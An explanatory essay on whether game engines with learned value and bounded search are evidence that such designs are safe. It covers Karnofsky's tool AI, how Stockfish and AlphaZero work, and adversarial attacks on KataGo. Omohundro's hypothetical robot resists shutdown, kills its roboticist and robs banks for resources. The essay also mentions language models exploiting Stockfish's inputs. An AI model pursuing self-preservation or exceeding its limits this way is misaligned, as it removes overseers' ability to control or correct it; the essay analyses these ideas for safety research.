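# Do chess engines, AlphaZero and MuZero show that learned value with bounded search is safe?

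## The argument from chess engines

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Nearly every strong engine combines a way of scoring positions with a search through the moves that could follow. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and engines have since pulled further ahead of the best human players. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the engine Stockfish at 3700 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, against a human record of 2882. Those ratings would make Stockfish a hundred-to-one favourite over Magnus Carlsen at his peak. In the late 2010s DeepMind extended the combination of scoring and search. Its program AlphaZero learned to score positions by playing against itself, and a successor, MuZero, also learned its own model of how a game unfolds.

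None of these programs ever did anything except play. Some writers find this encouraging. Tom Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, offers chess as "a message of hope" from a field in which superhuman machines have been ordinary for decades. Turned into an argument about how to build AI in general, the thought runs like this:

1. Chess engines, AlphaZero and MuZero pair a function that scores situations with a search of limited size.
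2. Programs of this kind became far stronger than any human at their games.
3. None of them became *world-directed*: none chose its outputs for their predicted effects on things outside the game.
4. So a *general-domain model* (a model trained on broad data, such as a large language model, that can represent people, computers and itself) should also stay a tool if its builders give it the same two parts.

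Few people dispute the premises. If the argument has a flaw, it is in the step from the premises to the conclusion, and examining that step requires knowing how an engine picks a move.

### How an engine picks a move

Chess is a *closed domain*. Rules inside the program determine which situations can arise, what a player may do in each, and what follows. Events outside the program cannot add a legal move or change who has won. Few tasks are like this. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos said, "Games are a very, very unusual thing", in a remark that Mind Matters (2021) reprinted from *Quanta Magazine*. Chess and Go are simpler still because both players can always see the whole board.

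The *action set* is everything a system can output that has an effect. For a chess engine, it is the set of legal moves in the current position, and White has twenty at the start of a game. The *world model* is whatever the system uses to predict what follows an action. In an ordinary engine, this is just the rules of chess, written as a routine that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. It does not represent the opponent's mood, the computer or the computer's power supply.

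*Tree search* means looking ahead by examining sequences of possible actions and scoring where they lead. In chess, White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, which makes 400 sequences, and the number multiplies with every further turn. Norbert Wiener observed in *Some moral and technical consequences of automation* (1960) that nobody can follow such a tree to its end in a complicated game, so game-playing machines rely on incomplete strategic evaluations, much as good but limited human players do. A *value function* provides such an evaluation by estimating how good a situation is for the player, and it can be written by hand or learned from data. A crude one for chess counts nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. The *search budget* is the number of positions or simulations, or the amount of time, allowed for one decision, such as a million positions or ten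 seconds. Many programs also have a *policy*, a function that gives each available action a probability of being chosen or tried. If an opponent has just captured a knight, a good policy might give recapturing a probability of 0.6 and pushing a pawn at the edge of the board almost none, so that most of the budget goes to the recapture.

A made-up position shows how the parts combine. White can take a pawn with the queen or make a quiet king move. Scored immediately, as chances of winning, the capture comes out at 0.70 and the king move at 0.55. The search then adds Black's replies. After the capture, Black's best reply traps the queen and White's chances drop to 0.10; after the king move they drop only to 0.52. The engine plays the king move. In symbols, for a position $s$ with legal moves $M(s)$, it plays

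$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M(s)} \hat{V}(s, m),$$

where $\hat{V}(s,m)$ is the score that the search brings back for move $m$ from the positions it reached within its budget.

In world-directed play, by contrast, an engine might prefer long games because its operator tends to leave the computer on until a game is over. Its moves would all still be legal, but it would be choosing them for their effect on the operator, and to do that it would need a world model that included an operator.

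### Karnofsky's tools

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early and influential case for building AI like such programs. In 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One part, reposted on a forum as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, said the Institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. *Tool AI*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, credits him with coining the term.

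Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes it changes the settings or ignores it. Karnofsky thought that essentially all software worked this way, and he named the chess engine Rybka alongside Google Search, Siri and IBM's question-answering system Watson. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Watson ran in what he called "agent mode" and spoke its answers, but its operators could instead have had it list its top candidates with a score beside each.

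Karnofsky described the tool and the agent as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action $A$ would maximise some parameter $P$, given a fixed data set $D$. The tool then reports $A$, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well, while the agent executes $A$. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose to have the program report its results without acting on them. Because the tool has no instruction to maximise a parameter, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect its report to deceive anyone. He thought it was a category error to describe such a program as wanting something.

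He concluded from this that a tool should be the default picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He also had an intuition, though he said he was not highly confident in it, that intelligence itself consists of considering actions and scoring them before carrying any out. One objection was that a system must act in order to gather data. He replied that a tool takes its data as given and can print a recommendation to collect more. Another was that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He replied that this called for security against those people, which is a different project from designing a friendly agent.

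Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the Institute. Several forum readers also thought a tool would become an agent as soon as somebody found that convenient. One described a program that works out the leading action for "peace on earth" and invites the user to press Enter. Two years later, humanity is gone. Displaying a recommendation protects people only if they can judge it.

Karnofsky's argument does not depend on limited search. His safeguard is that the program has no instruction to execute what it recommends. Chess is a poor test of that safeguard, because engines are just as harmless when they play one another automatically, with no human approving the moves, as when they suggest moves for a human to study. The missing execution step therefore cannot be what made Rybka safe, though it may be a good precaution elsewhere.

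### Omohundro's robot

Four years before Karnofsky's critique, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had used chess for the opposite purpose. He claimed that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care, because it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for people's safety (Omohundro 2008).

His fullest account of why is in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, which rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. It picks whatever action leads to the highest expected utility. A future in which someone has unplugged the robot contains no more wins and so scores very low, and any action that makes unplugging less likely scores higher. If the roboticist seems likely to keep trying,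 killing him scores higher still, and nothing in the utility function counts against murder. The robot also has a reason to rob banks, because money buys chess books, tutors and computing power. Even a harmless-looking upgrade, such as rewriting the robot to play checkers as well, is a loss by its present utility function because it would mean less chess.

Nobody has to program an AI to stay on, hold resources or keep the same goal, because these are useful for nearly any goal. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives". In a 2008 talk, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said the argument applied whether the builders used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But in the same talk he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal "by taking actions in the world". Karnofsky complained that nearly the same phrase in Omohundro's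 2008 paper put the conclusion into the definition, because if AI means something that pursues goals in the world, there can be no such thing as a tool AI.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares later gave the argument a mathematical form, and their version makes it easy to see what it needs. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, the universe is a collection of regions. In every region the agent chooses from a set of available actions, which change the state of that region and may consume or produce resources that the agent can use anywhere. Its utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions, and it adopts the best strategy among all the feasible ones:

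$$\arg\max_{\text{strategy} \,\in\, \text{Feasible}} U(\text{strategy}).$$

An agent is indifferent to a region if its utility there is the same whatever happens. The agent's plan might leave such a region idle even though some course of action there would produce resources and replace whatever it used. The paper's example is building solar panels, which takes energy that the panels later return. If the action needs only resources that the plan had left over, adding it never makes the agent worse off, and the extra resources may let it do better elsewhere. So an agent that is indifferent to the region where humans live has no reason to leave it alone.

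The result does not hold when this model is applied to a real chess engine, because the board is the only region and the only actions are legal moves, none of which yields money, electricity or processor time. The engine does show something like the drives on the board. It guards its queen and takes undefended pawns because both help it reach checkmate, although the rules award nothing for either.

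### The reply from the board

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht, answers Omohundro directly along these lines. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only relative to the search space that its designers gave it. More computing power would let the program cover more of that space, but could not lead it to a plan outside the space, where "winning" is not defined for the program. The post also considers the objection that one could widen the space to include tactics from beyond the game. It replies that this begs the question, because nobody should be surprised if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants kills its opponent after being taught chess.

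This is right about chess engines, but it concedes much of Omohundro's argument, because the drone is more or less the machine he had in mind. Responsible Intelligent Systems grants that a system with chess as its goal and the world as its search space would find the tactics he described, but denies that anything now called a chess program is such a system.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post, argues that many different utility functions look like "trying to win" when tested only on legal chess moves, but that few of them would look like trying to win out in the world. Training on chess does not favor those few, and if anything it works against them, because any part of the network used for the world beyond the board is unavailable for chess. That seems a good reason to expect that an engine with a learned value function has no hidden goals beyond chess. But this reasoning depends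 on the training being narrow, and a respondent to the post replied that the worry about AGI is that nobody will train it on a narrow domain.

Other critics questioned the robot itself. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that predictions like Omohundro's assume one particular design, a logical reasoner with an explicit utility function over states of the world, and that nobody had yet built a general intelligence of that kind. Humans, the general intelligences that do exist, work in a looser way that he thought much less prone to such single-mindedness. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, were more sympathetic. They judged it nearly certain that a generic AI *could* develop the drives, but argued that the claim that it very likely *would* needs assumptions Omohundro had not defended,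 such as that a system gains more than it risks by turning itself into a strict utility maximiser. Many people, after all, turn down power and show little interest in becoming more rational. Armstrong and colleagues suggested treating the robot as an idealisation, like supply and demand curves in economics, and asking how any real design departs from it.

A chess engine and Omohundro's robot both take an argmax, which means they choose the option with the highest score. The engine chooses from $M(s)$, a few dozen legal moves, while the robot chooses from everything a robot could do, including hiring a tutor and hurting a roboticist. Each side is right about the machine it describes. Karnofsky himself later used chess to support Omohundro's side when he wrote in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* that AI systems may "aim" for states of the world much as a chess-playing AI aims for checkmate.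 Both can select in the same way, but from completely different sets of states.

### What a precedent has to show

Chess engines are a useful precedent for a general-domain model only if the model shares the feature that made the engines safe. Chess engines have a value function and limited search. They also choose only among legal moves, model nothing beyond the board and, if they learned at all, trained only on chess. Because every ordinary engine has all of these features, decades of harmless play alone cannot establish which of them made the engines safe.

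Without a search budget, Stockfish could follow every line to the end of the game and, by the Utrecht argument about search spaces, would play perfect chess. The limit on search therefore does not explain why the program is confined to chess. If the scoring function and search stayed the same but the program had a robot's action set and a world model that included the roboticist, it would still fit the description in the argument's opening premise, but it would be the machine Omohundro warned about.

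Chess offers no evidence about whether a small enough search budget would stop even the robot from finding a plan to protect its power supply, because chess contains no such plan to find at any budget. A defender of the argument can claim that it would, and may be right.

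## Deep Blue and Stockfish: evaluating positions and searching ahead

An engine with limited computation can search further ahead if it has to examine fewer positions to choose a move. The standard way to reduce that number is alpha-beta pruning, which is older than Deep Blue and which Stockfish still uses.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

*Minimax* is a rule for combining scores when one player's gain is the other's loss. White picks the move with the highest score, on the assumption that Black will answer with the reply that makes the score lowest. If the search covers one move by each side, the score it brings back for White's move $m$ in position $s$ is

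$$\hat{V}(s,m) = \min_{r}\, v(s_{m,r}),$$

where $s_{m,r}$ is the position after move $m$ and Black's reply $r$, and $v$ is the value function. A deeper search alternates between maximum and minimum all the way down. It applies $v$ only to the positions at the bottom, called the leaves.

Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The leaf scores below are in pawns, and higher is better for White.

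| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Minimax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| B | −0.2 | +1.4 (skipped) | +0.8 (skipped) | −0.2 |
| C | +0.7 | +0.1 | −2.0 (skipped) | −2.0 |

Plain minimax scores all nine leaves and plays A. *Alpha-beta pruning* gets the same answer by scoring only six. It scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +0.3. The first reply to B scores −0.2. Black picks the reply with the lowest score, so B is worth at most −0.2 and cannot beat A, and the search skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +0.7, so C could still beat A, but the second scores +0.1, so the search skips the third. That third reply would lower C's value to −2.0, but White would play A whatever the three skipped leaves scored.

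The saving depends on the order. A search that took C first, then B, then A would find each move better than the last and would have to score all nine leaves. In the best order it would need only five. In general, with $b$ moves in every position and a depth of $d$ half-moves (a half-move is one turn by one side), plain minimax scores $b^d$ leaves, and alpha-beta at its best scores

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1.$$

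For 35 moves per position and a search four half-moves deep, that is 2,449 leaves instead of 1,500,625. If moves are ordered well, an engine can search roughly twice as deep with the same computation. Even a small machine can play decent chess this way. *AlphaDeepChess*, a university thesis, describes an engine built around alpha-beta that reached a rating of 1900 on the website Lichess while running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

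### Deep Blue's chips

Deep Blue grew out of ChipTest and Deep Thought, two machines built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. ChipTest searched roughly 500,000 positions a second, and Deep Thought roughly 700,000. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, and part of its team soon moved to IBM.

The 1997 Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes and 16 special-purpose chess chips per node, 480 in all. Ordinary processors searched the first few moves in software and passed the resulting positions to the chips. Each chip had its own circuits for generating moves, evaluating positions and running alpha-beta, so it could search the last few half-moves by itself and return a score. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. At full speed, all the chips together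 would have searched about a billion positions a second, but the machine averaged about 200 million, partly because it is hard to keep hundreds of chips busy on one tree.

People designed the value function. It recognised about 8,000 patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated arrangements of several pieces, and added up a weight for each one present:

$$v(s) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s).$$

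Here $f_i(s)$ measures pattern $i$ in the position and $w_i$ is its weight, which the team set largely by hand. The designers wanted to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, along with terms for the known weaknesses of computer players. They also left connections for external hardware in case they found new weaknesses after making the chips.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. A member of the IBM team sat at the board and moved the pieces for it.

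Hsu thought a redesigned chip searching 30 million positions a second might let a desktop computer beat the world champion. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, is stronger than any human without special chips, even on low-end hardware. On the most powerful machines, it searches more than 500 million positions a second.

### How Stockfish spends its budget

Stockfish is a free, open-source engine that volunteers maintain. It searches by *iterative deepening*, first to a depth of one half-move, then two, and so on. Each search takes little time compared with the next, and the engine uses its results to decide which moves to try first, an ordering that alpha-beta needs. If time runs out, the engine can play the move it found at the last completed depth. A large table in memory stores the results for positions it has already searched, because different sequences of moves often lead to the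 same position.

With alpha-beta alone, Stockfish would reach only around depth 8 or 10, even at millions of positions a second, according to an estimate in the project's FAQ. It searches much deeper by discarding moves that merely look unpromising. After the first few moves in its ordering, it may skip the remaining quiet ones or search them less deeply, and it extends lines that contain checks. At the end of each line, it keeps following captures until the position is quiet, because stopping halfway through an exchange could make it misjudge who comes out ahead.

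The project measures the effect with a branching factor, defined as the number of positions searched raised to the power 1/depth. Stockfish 15.1's branching factor fell to about 1.5 at high depths, compared with the 20 to 40 legal moves in a typical position. At depth 50, that implies a search of $1.5^{50}$, or about 640 million, positions, which a fast machine can complete in seconds.

Unlike alpha-beta, this kind of pruning can change the result of the search. Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate until it reaches a high depth, although plain minimax would have found it early on. So "bounded search" describes such an engine only loosely, because the budget limits how many positions the engine examines but not how far ahead they are, and it doesn't guarantee that the engine examines every position a few moves ahead.

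In a timed game, Stockfish also limits how long it spends on each move. It calculates a target and a hard maximum from the time remaining and any time added per move. After each completed depth, it compares the time used with the target. It lengthens the target if its best move keeps changing or its score is falling, and shortens it if the best move has stayed the same. If it reaches the maximum in the middle of a depth, it stops and plays the best move it has found.

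This is probably the closest an ordinary engine comes to managing a resource outside the board, but it uses a formula that programmers wrote, not the tree search. The tree contains only chess moves, so minimax never compares winning a pawn with getting the organisers to add an hour to the clock.

### From hand-written evaluation to NNUE

For its first twelve years Stockfish, like Deep Blue, used an evaluation that people had written. It combined terms for material, pawn structure, king safety and piece mobility. Developers proposed changes and tested them on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays modified versions of the engine against the current one. Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in the twelve months after Fishtest began, and by June 2026 the network had played more than 10 billion games, according to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*.

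In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added an alternative, a small neural network called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"). Programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess, had invented the design, and others adapted it for Stockfish. The network takes basic facts about the board, mainly which piece is on which square, and outputs a score. The developers trained it on scores that moderately deep searches had given to millions of positions. It therefore learned to estimate, without searching, roughly what score a search would have produced, and Stockfish could use these better estimates in its own search.

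The name refers to a trick that makes the network fast enough. In simplified form, its first layer adds up one list of numbers for every piece on its square. When a knight goes from g1 to f3, most of that sum stays the same, so the engine only has to subtract one list and add another:

$$h' = h - w_{\text{knight, g1}} + w_{\text{knight, f3}}.$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the sums before and after the move. An ordinary processor without a graphics card can then evaluate a position in less than a millionth of a second.

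Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two matches between the engine with its new neural-network evaluation and the engine with its old one. In 60,000 fast games on a single processor thread, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games on eight threads with twice the time, the gain was about 89. A lead of 90 points means scoring roughly 63 per cent, where evenly matched players would each score 50. The error margins are small, and the two versions were nearly identical apart from the evaluation.

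Later that month the developers made the engine a hybrid, according to the wiki article *Stockfish NNUE*. It used the network when the two sides had about equal material and kept the faster hand-written rules for other positions. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first version to use the network by default. Against Stockfish 11 it would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost, a pair being two games from the same opening with the colours reversed.

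Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the project's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*. The network typically halved the number of positions searched per second, but its better evaluations more than made up for the reduced search.

Stockfish has improved steadily since then. Version 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15, versions 17 and 18 each gained up to 46 over the version before, and version 19 gained up to 44 more. The latest network learned from hundreds of billions of positions, which the developers scored with a network from Leela Chess Zero. Leela is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, which had won a match against a version of Stockfish that used a hand-written evaluation function.

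Stockfish also still wins tournaments. It beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 points to 41 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026. This was Stockfish's nineteenth title and its twelfth in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Ratings on the human scale, such as the 3700 quoted earlier, are much less certain than these results. The Stockfish project considers such a rating almost impossible to measure, because a human would have to play Stockfish long enough to get at least a few wins and draws.

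### What goes in and what comes out

Stockfish relies on a separate program to draw the board. The two exchange short messages under a standard called the Universal Chess Interface (UCI). All messages are sent as text over standard input and output, according to Shredder Chess' *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006).

The engine receives:

- a position, either as a description of the board or as a starting position and a list of moves;
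- limits on the search, such as the time on both clocks, a depth, a number of positions or a fixed number of milliseconds, and sometimes a list of the only moves to consider;
- settings, such as how many processor threads and how much memory to use;
- data files, namely the network's weights and, if the user has them, endgame tables that give the correct result for every position with few pieces (the seven-piece set takes up about 17 terabytes);
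- commands to get ready, start, stop, begin a new game or quit, and a notice that the opponent has played the expected move.

It can output:

- its name, its available settings and a signal that it is ready;
- reports during the search, with the depth, the score, the number of positions searched and the best line so far;
- a best move, sometimes with the reply it expects;
- error messages and, if a user requests them, speed tests, a log or a copy of its network in a file. Wikipedia's *Universal Chess Interface* lists the export command among Stockfish's optional extras.

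The engine cannot check whether a position it receives came from an honest game, and some language models playing against it later exploited this. If the position is invalid, Stockfish 19 prints an error and shuts down. Omohundro's robot would have seen being shut down as a catastrophe, but in Stockfish it is a fixed routine that the search does not control.

A search ends when the engine's time management stops it, when it reaches a limit on depth, positions or time, when it finds a checkmate within a number of moves the user has specified, or when it receives a stop command. In "infinite" mode, which players use to analyse a position for as long as they like, the engine must keep searching until someone tells it to stop. The computer's speed and memory still limit the search, but there is no set budget for the decision. The engine still returns a score and a legal move, which is practical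 support for the view that the budget is not what confines the engine's actions to chess.

The switch to NNUE is similar evidence about the value function. When the network was first added, users could turn it on or off with a single setting. With it on, the engine played much better chess, but it received the same kinds of messages and could output nothing new. It also became harder to understand, because a network's weights are harder for a programmer to read than a hand-written rule about pawns. This posed no danger outside the game. Even with random numbers in the network, Stockfish would play legal chess, though terribly, because its confinement never depended on the evaluation being good or intelligible.

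Stockfish was just as confined before it used a learned evaluation, so it is hard to credit learned value with keeping it safe. The switch to a learned evaluation also doesn't suggest that learning one is dangerous in itself, at least when the training is as narrow as NNUE's.

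## AlphaZero and KataGo: a value function learned from self-play

Stockfish's network learned to imitate scores that searches had already produced. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017, started with random numbers in its network and learned from the results of games against itself. Nobody wrote its value function or policy by hand, so "learned value with bounded search" describes AlphaZero better than it describes Stockfish. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, learns by much the same method. It is open source, so researchers have tested its learned value much harder than outsiders could test AlphaZero's.

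Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero as a single network with two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

Here $s$ is a position and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ gives each move a probability, and the value $v$ estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In chess the input is 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. Most record which pieces stood on which squares over the last eight positions, and the rest hold facts such as castling rights and the move count. The policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero.

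### One simulation

AlphaZero uses this network inside a *Monte Carlo tree search*. Older programs of this type judged a position by playing random moves from it until the game ended, which is where the name comes from. AlphaZero uses $v$ instead. The search builds its tree by repeating a short procedure, a *simulation*, hundreds or thousands of times:

1. Select: start at the current position and follow moves through the tree, choosing one at each position by the rule below, until the path reaches a position that is not in the tree yet.
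2. Expand: add that position to the tree.
3. Evaluate: run the network on it to get $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$. If the game is over there, use the actual result.
4. Back up: update the average value of every move along the path, reversing the sign on the opponent's turns.

At position $s$, the selection rule picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+n(s,a)}.$$

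- $Q(s,a)$ is the average value that simulations have brought back for the move so far.
- $P(s,a)$ is the move's prior, the probability that the policy gave it.
- $n(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have already gone through the move.
- $N(s)$ is the number that have gone through any move from this position.
- $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks for a move each time the search chooses it.

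Suppose $c$ is 1.25 and the search has visited the moves from some position 10 times in total. The square root of 10 is about 3.16, so the second term is about $3.95 \times P/(1+n)$.

| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $n$ | Average value $Q$ | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The next simulation tries B, although the policy preferred A. If it reaches a bad position and returns a value of −0.35, this fourth visit lowers B's average from 0.25 to 0.10. The totals become about 0.46 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.01 for C, so the following simulation tries A. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits when the search budget runs out.

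KataGo follows nearly the same rule but treats untried moves differently (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). An untried move has no average of its own, so KataGo starts from the average for the position before it and subtracts a penalty that grows with the combined prior of the moves the search has already tried.

Averaging differs from minimax, which Deep Blue and Stockfish use. A neural network sometimes misjudges a position badly, and under minimax one such error can propagate up the tree to the current position. Silver and colleagues suggest that such errors tend to cancel in an average over many positions, but they cancel only if some are too high and others too low. If the network makes the same mistake about every position in a part of the tree, the average will contain that mistake too.

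### Training on its own games

AlphaZero trains by playing both sides of a game, running 800 simulations for every move. It adds some random noise to the priors at the current position, so that the search occasionally tries moves the policy thinks little of, and it chooses each move with a probability proportional to its visits. When the game ends, the program works out the result $z$ from the rules: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each position from the game becomes a training example with two labels, the result and the shares of visits $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ that the search gave to the moves. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

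$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2.$$

The first term is smallest when the value predicts the result, and the second is smallest when the policy matches the visit shares. The last term discourages very large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

If 800 simulations give moves A, B and C from the table 200, 560 and 40 visits, their visit shares are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. With the old priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the policy term is about 1.09. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the policy matched the visit shares, so training moves probability from A to B. If the network valued the position at 0.10 and the player then won, the value term is $(1-0.10)^2 = 0.81$, and training raises the estimate. One game is weak evidence that a position is good, but over millions of games the estimates settle near the average result.

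The improved policy then guides the next search, which starts roughly where the previous one left off and usually improves on it. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used a new network to generate games only after it had beaten the best earlier network by a clear margin. AlphaZero drops that check and continually updates one network. The loop would be harder to run on a general model, because most tasks have no rules that determine $z$.

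A full training run made 700,000 updates on 4,096 positions each, while 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generated games. Chess took nine hours and 44 million games, shogi 12 hours and 24 million, and Go 34 hours and 21 million. These figures are from the 2017 version. Scientific American, writing about the 2018 version, reports around 60 million self-play games.

DeepMind described AlphaZero as a general algorithm, and the method was the same in all three games apart from details such as the amount of noise. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

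### The matches against Stockfish

In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish 8 after about four hours of training. In a 100-game match in 2017, played at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Scientific American reports that it won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match in 2018, which leaves 839 draws. That is a score of about 57 per cent, or a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. Stockfish gained more than that in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

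AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a much smaller search. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. At one minute per move, that is roughly 4.8 million positions against 4.2 billion. AlphaZero made up the difference by spending its simulations on moves that its policy and value rated highly. Its strength also rose faster than Stockfish's when both programs had more time to think, so it still had much to gain from more search.

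### What the training labels can depend on

Nothing outside the game could change the labels used to train AlphaZero's value function, so training did not reward learning about the outside world. The function could in principle have learned something about it anyway, since nobody wrote the function by hand and nobody can easily read it.

The result $z$ comes from the rules of the game. The program checks whether the final position is checkmate or a draw. If a chess or shogi game runs past a maximum length, the program stops it and records a draw. It scores Go games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without a referee. The visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ come from the search, which uses only the network, the rules and random numbers. The search is limited by the number of simulations, so a slower computer would take longer to produce the labels but would not change them,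 and a power cut could end the training run but could not change the result of a game.

Representing the engineers at DeepMind would not have improved the network's predictions, because nothing about the engineers affects who wins a game of self-play. They also do not appear in the 119 input grids.

If $z$ were instead a rating from spectators of how exciting they found the game, the network, the search and the 800 simulations could all stay the same, but facts about the spectators would help to predict the label. A value function that captured those facts would steer the search towards moves that excite people. The program would then be world-directed, though it still made only legal moves. AlphaZero's learned value function is about the board because its target is about the board. More computing power would allow more simulations or more games, but the labels would still record the game's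 result.

The rules define a win but don't limit how strange a winning strategy can be, as researchers showed when they trained a program to beat KataGo.

### How an amateur-level program beats KataGo

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo as a way to learn from self-play with less computation. KataGo surpassed the final version of ELF OpenGo, an earlier program of AlphaZero's type, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Like AlphaZero, it trains a policy to match its search and a value to predict the game's result. KataGo's developers measure search in *visits*, which are roughly equivalent to AlphaZero's simulations. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the network they attacked plays like a weak professional, and that it surpasses the best humans at around 128 visits per move.

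Training by self-play gave reason to expect that such a program would be hard to exploit. The program always plays an opponent of equal strength, and mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo had also learned from tens of millions of games.

To look for weaknesses anyway, Wang and colleagues trained an *adversary*, a program whose only purpose is to beat one fixed opponent. The adversary can place stones or pass, like any player. During training, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights. The adversary learns like AlphaZero, except that it plays KataGo instead of itself and trains only on its own moves. In its tree search, it uses the selection rule above on its own turns and samples a move from KataGo's policy on KataGo's turns. It began against early, weak versions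 of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning.

The adversary therefore searches with a world model that includes a particular opponent, and it picks moves for their effect on what that opponent will do next. Stockfish does not do this. But the adversary's target is still the result of a Go game, and it can still only place a stone or pass, so its model of KataGo is only useful for beating KataGo at Go.

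The first adversary took one corner and left a few stones scattered in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, then passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and won on points because Tromp-Taylor rules do not count an area with enemy stones in it as territory. Two human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them. But KataGo had trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, and the researchers had switched off its options for more human-like play. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

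This trick hardly worked once KataGo was allowed to search, and the researchers blocked it completely by forbidding KataGo to pass too early. When they repeated the attack on the blocked version, the new adversary found a more serious weakness. In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and a group is captured when no empty point is left next to it. The adversary leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually fails to save itself by capturing the stones inside the ring first, a move even an amateur would see.

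Against KataGo without search, this *cyclic* adversary won all 1,048 test games. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated for training KataGo.

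For most of a losing game, KataGo's value function gives KataGo a more than 99 per cent chance of winning. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

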